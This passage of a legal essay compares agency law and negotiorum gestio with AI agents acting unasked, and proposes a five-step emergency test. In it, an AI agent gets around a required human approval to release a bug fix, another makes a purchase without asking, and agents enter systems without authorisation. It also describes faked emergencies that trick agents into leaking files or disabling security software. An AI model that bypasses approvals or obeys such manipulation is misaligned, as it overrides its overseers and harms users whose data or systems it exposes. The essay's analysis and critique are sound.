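The woman's ignorance protects her only until she learns what has happened. If she reads the message in the morning and lets the roofers come back for a second day, she is knowingly managing the owner's affair from then on. She may also be responsible for relying on an unsuitable AI agent, like the man in Paul's case who chose Lucius Titius imprudently. Under the current Restatement, principals are similarly liable for carelessness in selecting, training or supervising an agent. Kolt suggests a comparable rule for the people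 who design, deploy and supervise AI agents. Such a rule would apply even if the deployer did not know about the particular act.

### When the AI agent acts for its own user

An AI agent that goes too far with its user's own affairs is a different case, because the user has already given it a task and the dispute is about how much that task allowed.

One member of IMDA's group described an AI agent that had fixed a bug in a company's software. The head of engineering had to approve any change before it went live, but he was off work in another time zone and nobody could reach him. The agent found a way around the approval step and released the fix.

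A human employee who did this would get little help from section 47 of the older Restatement or section 665 of the BGB. The person who should have decided was out of reach, which might suggest agency of necessity, but IMDA mentions no danger in waiting until he was back at work. The company had also provided for this kind of decision by requiring his approval.

Most instructions leave more room for interpretation. Kolt considers a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform, without specifying which platform to use, what to sell or how to find customers. Human agents fill such gaps through implied authority, which covers whatever they can reasonably understand their instructions to include. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, compare this with value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values even where nobody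 has specified exactly what to do.

In one of Desai and Riedl's examples, an employer tells an assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant pays $150 for a courier, although two other services would have cost $100 and $75. The assistant probably had implied authority to do this, since the employer wanted the document there quickly and had set no spending limit. In a variation, the employer sets a limit of $100, and the assistant might have to pay the extra $50 personally.

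An AI agent can't pay for what it buys, so someone else has to. In 2025 a *Washington Post* reporter found that OpenAI's Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including delivery, without asking first. The shop had received an ordinary order from a customer's account and had no reason to suspect a problem. UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, has drafted a model law on automated contracting and explains that contracts come from expressions of will, which people can communicate through computers without immediate human involvement. On this view the reporter is probably bound because Operator was a means of placing orders, much like a website form, and not because it had authority as an agent. Whether OpenAI should refund the money is then a matter between it and its customer.

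No extended work seems to apply agency of necessity or negotiorum gestio to AI. Kolt comes closest, in a discussion of AI agents that create other AI agents to help them. Under the current Restatement, an agent who can't communicate with the principal in an emergency may appoint a subagent if necessary to protect the principal's interests. Kolt thinks the rule could perhaps be adapted to AI, but doubts that agency law can deal with all the problems of delegation between machines.

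### Divided loyalty

A human agent must put the principal's interests first. Desai and Riedl imagine a user who tells an AI agent to buy a phonograph for less than $450. The agent buys one for $350, although another seller sells the same model for $300. The company behind the agent may earn a commission from the more expensive seller. The user has stayed within budget and may never learn that he overpaid.

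Desai and Riedl also point to the specification that OpenAI published for its models in February 2025, which ranks a platform's instructions above a developer's and a developer's above a user's. In one of its examples, a shop's assistant declines to sell a competitor's product and offers the shop's own products instead. Desai and Riedl say that if such a system were an agent in law, it would be the agent of the company that deployed it.

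Cheong and colleagues go further and argue that an AI agent can never give its user undivided loyalty, because trainers, hosts and service providers all impose rules on it. Some of those rules are justified. A human estate agent told to hide a crack in a house from buyers will probably refuse, if only because she could lose her licence, but an AI system without safeguards might write the false description.

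This argument treats two different things as disloyalty. An AI system that refuses to help with fraud acts as any honest agent would, because an agent owes obedience only to lawful instructions. Choosing the more expensive phonograph to earn a commission is a breach of loyalty, and a company could avoid it without removing any safeguards.

A more basic objection to using agency law is that it depends on consent from both sides, and software can't consent to anything. Desai and Riedl accept this, as does Kolt, so they use agency law to identify what can go wrong with AI agents without claiming that it applies to them directly. The objection shows that a user and a piece of software can't be principal and agent, but it doesn't prevent a court from deciding that the user acted through the software. Consent is less of a problem for negotiorum gestio, because the owner never agrees to the intervention,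 but the doctrine still requires a person who meant to help the owner.

### When it acts on a stranger's property

The owner of the torn roof has no relationship with the woman's AI agent or with whoever deployed it. In England she couldn't have bound him to a contract with a roofer by signing the order herself, and using an AI agent doesn't give her that power. If her help was justified and she counts as the intervener, a civil-law court could make him repay the £400.

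A company's motives may cause more difficulty than hers. Suppose the house-watching service sends its own roofers to its customers' neighbours and then bills those neighbours at the full rate. The Draft Common Frame of Reference, a model code written by academics, would probably exclude the company because its main intention is to make money. German law is more tolerant of mixed motives, but a German court might compare the company to an heir-hunter who does unrequested work in the hope of a contract.

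An AI agent can also intervene without sending anyone to the house. If a pipe bursts in the owner's kitchen, the agent might use an old password to get into his home control system and turn off the water. If the woman had forced the side gate to reach the stopcock, the common-law defence of necessity might well have protected her. But under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by getting into a program or data when she knows that nobody entitled to consent has done so. The Act refers to consent, not to what the owner would have wanted, and it doesn't mention necessity, although a court might still allow the defence.

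A careful deployer who tells her AI agent in advance to enter a neighbour's system in an emergency strengthens her claim to be an intervener, but she also provides evidence that she knew the access was unauthorised. A deployer who knew nothing about the access probably committed no offence under that section, but she has a much weaker claim to recover her expenses.

An AI agent may need the platform's permission as well as the account owner's. Desai and Riedl mention Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, whose AI agent shopped on Amazon for its users. Amazon accused Perplexity of covertly entering customer accounts and disguising the software as a person browsing, and won a preliminary injunction. The ruling isn't final and the shopping wasn't urgent, but the case suggests that a platform may be able to keep out an AI agent even when the customer wants it there. An agent that enters a stranger's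 account doesn't have the customer's permission either.

### Sons, slaves and wards

Roman law already had to deal with interveners who could act but could not own property, such as slaves and sons under their father's power. Lawyers have looked to Roman law for ideas about AI, for example in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence*.

In Scott's translation of the Digest, Ulpian considers a son who takes it upon himself to manage someone else's business. He thinks it just that the principal should be able to sue the father too, if the son has property of his own or the father has profited from what the son did. The son's property here means a fund that the father legally owned but let the son manage. Roman law generally limited a father's liability in such cases to the value of that fund and whatever the father had gained. The same rule applied to the owner of a female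 slave who managed somebody's business.

The father could be liable even if he hadn't ordered the intervention. This is a useful model for a deployer who didn't know what her AI agent was doing, because the principal could sue her without having to prove what she intended.

The jurists also considered interveners whose status changed. A freed slave did not have to account for what he had done in slavery, unless it was too closely connected with what he did afterwards. In Ulpian's example, a slave buys land and builds a house on it, and the house falls down. If he rents out the land after he is freed, he has to account only for the rent. By analogy, if one company sells an AI agent to another, the buyer shouldn't normally have to answer for what the agent did before the sale.

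Roman law held wards (children under a guardian) liable only for what they had gained, whether they had managed another person's affairs or somebody had managed theirs without the guardian's authority. Section 682 of the BGB similarly protects interveners who lack full legal capacity. These rules exist to protect children and others who can't look after their own interests. That purpose doesn't apply to a company, even if it argues that its liability should stop at its gain because its AI agent also lacks legal capacity. The company's position is closer to the father's than to the ward's.

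The comparison has limits, even apart from the fact that slaves were people whom the law treated as property. A son or a slave could mean to help someone, so the jurists could find the necessary intention in the intervener himself. A modern court would have to find that intention in the deployer, or take an approach like Gervais and Nay's and treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional for this purpose.

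The limit on the father's liability is also hard to apply to AI agents, which have no fund unless someone sets one aside for them. Kolt notes that the philosopher Matthew Oliver has discussed making AI programs legal persons with assets from which they could pay damages. This might guarantee victims some compensation, but if the fund also capped the deployer's liability, a company could give its AI agents very little money and leave victims with the rest of the loss.

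### Losses that agency law leaves open

If roofers hired by the AI agent bring down the bedroom ceiling, the owner may not care whether anyone counts as an intervener, because he has other claims. He can sue the roofers if they were careless, and the deployer in negligence if it failed to take reasonable care over what its AI agent might do to other people's property.

According to IMDA, a deployer's argument that nobody could have foreseen what its AI agent did often fails, because courts generally ask whether the type of harm was foreseeable, not exactly how it came about. A company that deploys a trading agent can foresee that the agent might lose other people's money through bad trades, so the company may still be liable if the agent steals from their accounts instead. Some members of the group thought that everybody now knows AI agents can be unpredictable, so anyone who uses them accepts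 the risk.

It is harder to prove who was at fault. The cause might be the user's instruction, the deployer's settings, a faulty tool or how the developer trained the model, and some members thought a claimant might never find out which. A few saw a useful analogy in *Rylands v Fletcher*, the 1868 English case in which water from a reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. Its rule makes a landowner liable without fault when something dangerous escapes from his land. Others were reluctant to class AI agents as dangerous things.

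Contracts help users more than strangers, though not always by much. The woman next door has probably accepted terms of service that limit what she can claim from the company and require arbitration. The owner hasn't accepted any terms, so they don't restrict his claims, but he normally can't enforce the company's promises to her.

The European Union's Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 avoids some of these problems. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market or enter service after that date. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Even a manufacturer that wasn't careless must compensate people for harm caused by its defective product, and it can't exclude this liability by contract. The injured person doesn't have to be a customer. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court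 can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, provided the claimant shows that this is likely.

Suppose the AI agent mistakes condensation for a leak and turns off the owner's heating in a hard frost, and his pipes burst. He may be able to claim the cost of the damage from the manufacturer without showing who made the mistake or whether anyone meant to help him. But the directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, and excludes property and data used only for work. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it can't help the woman recover the £400 from the owner, or help a user whose AI agent has ordered an expensive roof that nobody wanted.

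Singapore has no comparable rule for AI, and IMDA's group advised against introducing one without further study. The members recognised that strict liability could spare users and strangers a complicated argument over fault, but worried that it might have no clear limits and make people less careful.

Kolt would divide liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who can afford to put it right. On that approach, a house-watching company should usually pay if its system sends roofers to houses that don't need them. The argument for making the company pay is weaker if the woman next door wrote the instruction to repair her neighbours' roofs, because she decided to involve the neighbours.

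## What the doctrines imply for AI systems in an emergency

Regardless of who pays for an AI agent's mistakes, someone must decide in advance what the agent should do in an emergency, such as when a storm tears open a roof. No statute or court has set a test for this. A deployer can infer one from the rules for human interveners, but that test would not be existing law.

### A test in five steps

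The AI system would go through these steps in order:

1. Is there a need to act now? If waiting for an answer will do no lasting harm, the system reports the problem and waits.
2. Can it reach the principal, or someone better placed to help? If it can do so in time, that person decides.
3. Does it know of a wish against what it is about to do? If so, it leaves the matter alone.
4. What is the smallest step that will hold the situation until a person can decide? It does that and nothing more.
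5. Afterwards it notifies the principal, stops, accounts for what it did and hands back control.

The first step is stricter than section 683 of the German Civil Code (BGB) and *Re F*, neither of which requires an emergency. An AI agent's principal will usually answer within hours, so the agent has no reason to guess what she wants if it can safely wait.

Legal systems differ most over the third step. The German test of real or presumed will suits an AI agent better than Lord Goff's reasonable-person test, because an agent that handles its user's messages and calendar has far more evidence of her wishes than a neighbour would. As applied to an AI agent, the test leaves out the power to override some refusals, because an agent that sees a chimney leaning over a pavement can have somebody ring the council instead.

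The rule for when an AI agent may stop should combine part of the French duty to carry on with part of the American freedom to leave. If an agent has moved half of a user's files, for example, it should finish the move or reverse it before it stops.

Passing the test settles only whether the AI system may act, not whether a contract binds the principal or who pays.

### Files that disappear overnight

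A photographer has an AI agent that sorts her pictures while she sleeps. At three in the morning it detects another program deleting her clients' folders at a few hundred files a minute. It calls her twice and gets no answer.

The agent can check whether it needs to act before she wakes. If her storage service keeps deleted files for thirty days, she loses nothing by sleeping until seven, and the agent should just leave a message. If the program is also emptying the bin, the pictures will be gone by morning, so the agent needs to act.

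The photographer may have wanted the pictures destroyed. Perhaps she promised a client to destroy some old ones and set the program to do it at night, and a note in her calendar would confirm this. Without any such sign, the agent can presume that a photographer doesn't want her current work destroyed.

The smallest step is to pause the program or, failing that, to copy the files to another folder in her account. She can undo either in a minute. Changing her passwords or paying a data recovery firm would go well beyond keeping things as they are, and new passwords might lock her out of her own computer.

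She has put the agent in charge of the files, so the English objection to strangers intervening doesn't apply. Section 47 of the older American Restatement and section 665 of the BGB would probably both cover a human assistant who paused the program. The two rules could lead to different results if she had told the assistant never to interfere with other software. An American court would ask whether that instruction provided for a situation like this one, and a German court would ask whether the assistant could assume she would approve.

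A missing permission is different from an instruction that didn't foresee the problem. If the agent's account can't pause other programs, the agent shouldn't look for a way around the restriction, because somebody may have set it for this kind of emergency. The agent in the last section did look for a way around a restriction when it released a bug fix without approval.

It is better to settle this in advance. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents whose users define what the agents can do on their own, with a separate check before the agents act. If the photographer has written a rule telling her agent to pause anything that deletes client folders, she has already authorised the pause, so it doesn't have to be justified by a doctrine of necessity.

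### A user who may be dying

A man who lives alone tells a chatbot that his chest hurts and his arm has gone numb, but that he doesn't want to bother anyone. The usual ground for acting without asking is missing, because the chatbot can ask him. It can also tell him to call an ambulance, explain why, and ask whether anybody is nearby. English and German law both let him refuse help if he understands the danger.

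Then he stops replying. Under Lord Goff's rule, a neighbour who saw him slumped in his chair could go in and help, but the chatbot can't see him. He may have collapsed, or he may be on the phone to the ambulance service, and people often stop typing for reasons unrelated to their health.

The chatbot also can't turn him on his side. At most, it can have someone alerted, which means passing on what he said in private. Lord Goff's rule excuses touching a person who can't consent, but an alert involves no touching, so the deployer would need a justification under privacy law instead.

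The law is less settled if the man has talked about killing himself. The threshold for doubting a person's capacity is low when there are only minutes to act, which supports a neighbour who holds on to him until the ambulance arrives. It gives weaker support for sending the police to his door because of a few messages, since nobody has seen him and the visit can end in detention.

### Ten million conversations

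A neighbour may face this decision once in her life, but the chatbot's deployer makes it for all users at the same time by choosing how much evidence triggers an alert.

Suppose that ten million conversations include 100 real emergencies, and that an automatic detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other conversations. It would find 95 emergencies and miss five, but it would also flag about 10,000 conversations in which nobody is in danger. Only about 0.94% of its alerts would be real.

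The problem is that emergencies are rare, not that the detector is bad. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares it to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Emergencies in the invented example are ten times rarer than the disease.

A deployer can improve the odds with a better detector or with human reviewers. The last row of the table assumes that reviewers throw out 99% of the false alarms and mistakenly throw out 5% of the real ones.

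| | Real emergencies reported | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 95 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Detector with a hundredth of the false alarms | 95 | About 100 | 49% |
| Original detector, then human review | About 90 | About 100 | 47% |

Review is easier to arrange than a detector that is a hundred times better, but it takes time. Reading 10,095 conversations at five minutes each would take more than 800 hours, and some of the people in them may need help within minutes.

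The result also depends on what counts as an emergency. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Among ten million users that would be 15,000 people, and a detector with the same error rates would be right in about 59% of its alerts. But presumably few of those 15,000 are about to die, so a detector that is fairly good at finding talk of suicide could still be poor at finding the people who need an ambulance.

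If fewer than one alert in a hundred is real, an alert alone can hardly support the reasonable belief in incapacity that section 5 of the Mental Capacity Act requires. It is still a good reason to ask the user how he is. Showing a helpline number to 10,000 people who don't need it is a small nuisance, but sending police to their homes would frighten many of them and keep officers from real emergencies.

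### What developers do when a life is at risk

Most of OpenAI's responses to an emergency stay within the ChatGPT conversation. ChatGPT shows local crisis lines, encourages users to contact professionals or people they trust, and directs them to emergency help in the most serious cases. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) also explains when the company contacts someone other than the user.

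Parents can link their account to their teenager's. They can't read the conversations, but OpenAI may notify them if its systems and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. OpenAI says it shares only what parents need to keep the teenager safe. *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (OpenAI, 2025) names both parents and emergency responders as possible recipients of this information.

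OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature for adults. A user names one adult, who must accept. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact and encourages the user to contact that person directly. Trained staff then review the case. If they share the concern, the contact receives a brief message with the general reason and a request to check in, but no transcript.

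This closely matches the ordered test. The user has agreed in advance, is told first, and has a chance to act for himself, and the message discloses as little as possible. OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour, which may be quick enough for a friend's phone call but would be far too slow for the man with chest pain. The feature also doesn't help people who never turned it on, and NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) warns that someone in crisis may find it difficult to set up.

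OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) said that the company might refer imminent threats of serious physical harm to others to the police, but was not referring self-harm cases, to respect users' privacy. Its April 2026 statement also mentions police only in connection with harm to others. German law draws a similar line when it overrides an owner's refusal if people on the pavement are in danger, but not if only his own bedroom is.

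The hard part is deciding what counts as imminent. In June 2025 OpenAI banned the account of a person who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the following February. About a dozen employees had reviewed the person's posts, according to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026), and the company decided that the posts showed no credible, imminent threat. It contacted the police only after the shooting.

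O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, then wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had made its criteria more flexible. The criteria no longer require a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account.

More flexible criteria should catch more real threats, but they will also send the police after more people who would never have hurt anyone. OpenAI made over 200 referrals between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and no count of arrests or charges. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether the share of referrals that involved real threats is closer to 1% or to 90%. OpenAI has promised a safety report in early 2027 but hasn't committed to publishing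 these numbers. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, responded to the shooting by arguing for more openness from AI companies rather than more reports to the police.

OpenAI defended its referrals by citing, among others, the case of a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. He spent 54 days in custody before his release with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies his guilt and complains that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. Whether or not the accusation is true, an intervener who had to account properly for her actions would hand over both sides of the conversation.

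Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, has a simpler rule for risks to human life. Claude should always refer the user to emergency services or give basic safety information, even if it can't go into more detail. A Claude chatbot that a business uses only to answer questions about train tickets should therefore still tell the man with chest pain to call an ambulance, though the rule leaves him to make the call.

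### A stranger's open database

An AI agent is comparing dentists' prices for its user when it comes across one clinic's patient records, which anyone on the internet can open without a password. The clinic is closed until Monday.

The records may have been open for two years or for ten minutes, and the agent can't tell whether anybody else has found them. Others are better placed to deal with the problem, including the clinic's computer support firm and the company that hosts the database. The agent should take the smallest useful step, which is to warn its user or deployer, who can pass the message on. It shouldn't download any patients' records as proof.

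If the AI system set a password itself, that would be the digital equivalent of the tarpaulin, and German and British law differ sharply on it. A German court might well find that the clinic would have wanted the password set, and so treat a deployer who had planned for such cases as a justified intervener. In Britain the deployer would face the same problem under the Computer Misuse Act as with the burst pipe, because nobody at the clinic has consented.

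An agent that finds a database from outside also has a practical reason for caution, because it doesn't know what depends on the database. The effects of a new password are harder to foresee than those of a tarpaulin on a roof, and might include cutting off the dentist on weekend duty from a patient's list of allergies.

The case for intervening is strongest if somebody is deleting the records at that moment. Even then the hosting company can usually cut off access faster and more safely, and it has a contract with the clinic. An agent that can reach the host doesn't need to enter the database. If nobody answers there either, some of the records may be lost, which is a drawback of keeping agents out of strangers' systems.

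### When several agents notice

Many agents may find the same database, so the clinic could receive a thousand warnings or none. Lord Goff's rule about leaving the job to a more appropriate person works at a railway accident, where a bystander can see whether a surgeon is there. It works badly if every agent assumes that another is dealing with the problem.

Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and there is now evidence of it among AI agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, made up of a project manager and eight programmers. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. A missed case was fatal and treatment was expensive. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient.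 It was impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

Teams of agents made less safe choices than single agents running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams. With two older models, the drop was only about one point for Sonnet 4.6 and about five for Opus 4.1.

Teams tested the whole program less often, so they found its failures less often, and they were less likely to try to fix the ones they found. Each programmer tended to stay within its own part of the work. Accounting for testing, discovery and attempted fixes reduced the average gap from 24 points to four. Teams also did worse in another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, but these behaviours explained less of the difference there.

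In the sepsis task, telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap, and neither did requiring programmers to report concerns to the manager. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent that was responsible for the whole system's safety and could change any file to protect it.

A deployer should therefore decide before an emergency which agent has to respond, and give it the permissions it will need. The other agents should report to it and check that it has answered. This amounts to a mandate, and it spares the agents from having to work out which of them is best placed to act. It doesn't help when the agents belong to different deployers and have no common manager, as in the case of the clinic. There, each agent should probably send its own warning, since a thousand messages do less harm than none.

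The study is a limited guide to emergencies. It tested only Anthropic's models, and its agents were building software or writing business proposals, not dealing with a live crisis. Srinivasan and colleagues also accept that staying within an assigned task can be sensible, because agents that take the initiative too freely can themselves cause harm.

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

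The law of unasked help developed for cases where people were hard to reach, but an AI agent can message its user's phone in a second. Most AI agents would therefore have no better excuse for acting without asking than the railway company that sold the tomatoes. They should have to show that they tried to reach the user through every channel the user gave them.

Some software emergencies are also over before anyone can answer a phone. Kolt doubts that people can effectively monitor AI agents that operate at unprecedented speed and scale, and the same doubt applies to the programs that such agents might need to stop. The photographer could lose thousands of pictures while her phone rings, so an AI system has some room to act without her answer, but only until she wakes up.

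A more worrying difference is that someone can fake an emergency to make an AI agent act. Someone might email the agent that its user is unconscious in hospital and that her doctors need her medical file sent to a particular address immediately. People fall for such tricks too, but a swindler has to persuade each person separately, whereas a message that fools one copy of a model will probably fool many others. Urgency also discourages the checks that would expose the fraud.

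The best protection against a faked emergency is to let the agent take only steps that would do little harm if the emergency weren't real. It could usually pause a deletion, for example, but not send money, passwords or private files. Even a pause can be dangerous, since an intruder might stage a false alarm to get the agent to switch off a security program, so the deployer has to decide in advance which programs the agent may pause.

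Financial liability makes people who intervene more careful, but it doesn't have that effect on software. A neighbour who may have to pay for a ruined bedroom has a reason to tie her knots properly. Riedl and Desai note that human agents can face financial and even criminal penalties, but software agents can't. The law therefore has to make the deployer or the developer pay.

This also weakens the case for forgiving mistakes. The lighter German standard for emergencies suits a neighbour who must act in a gale with no time to think. A deployer may have had months to decide what her AI agent should do in a gale. If she had that time and still chose a bad rule, she shouldn't benefit from the lighter standard.

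### Protecting or only warning

The photographer's situation best illustrates the case for letting AI systems take protective steps. If her agent only sends messages, she wakes to find her work lost and a precise record of how it happened. Hardly anyone would want that, and the pause that would have saved the pictures takes only a minute to undo. Having AI systems do nothing is also a policy that applies to millions of people. The study of AI teams gives the case for protective steps some support too, because reporting a problem to a manager was not enough to get it fixed.

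People who would rather AI systems only warned and asked can reply that the weakest part of letting a system act unasked is relying on its own belief that there is an emergency. The system may be mistaken or tricked, and it then also chooses the response. A habit of acting on what users would have wanted may also spread to ordinary days, when the system could have asked them. Users who want more protection can say so beforehand, which cargo owners could rarely do for every accident at sea.

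The last argument has merit, but many people never change their settings, so somebody has to choose the default. For a user's own files, a brief pause within the agent's existing permissions seems the better default, because the user can easily reverse a mistake later. For a stranger's database, the agent should do no more than give a warning, because nobody there has given it any permission and it knows too little about what its help might break.

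The case of the man with chest pain is harder, because he can't answer a warning once he has lost consciousness, and silence alone is too weak a reason to send an ambulance. But a few minutes earlier, when he could still answer, the chatbot could have asked whether it might alert someone if he stopped replying, and whom. The deployer would have to build a way to send the alert, and the man might refuse. If he agreed, nobody would have to guess what he wanted, and his silence would be much stronger evidence of an emergency than silence from a user who might simply have put down the phone.
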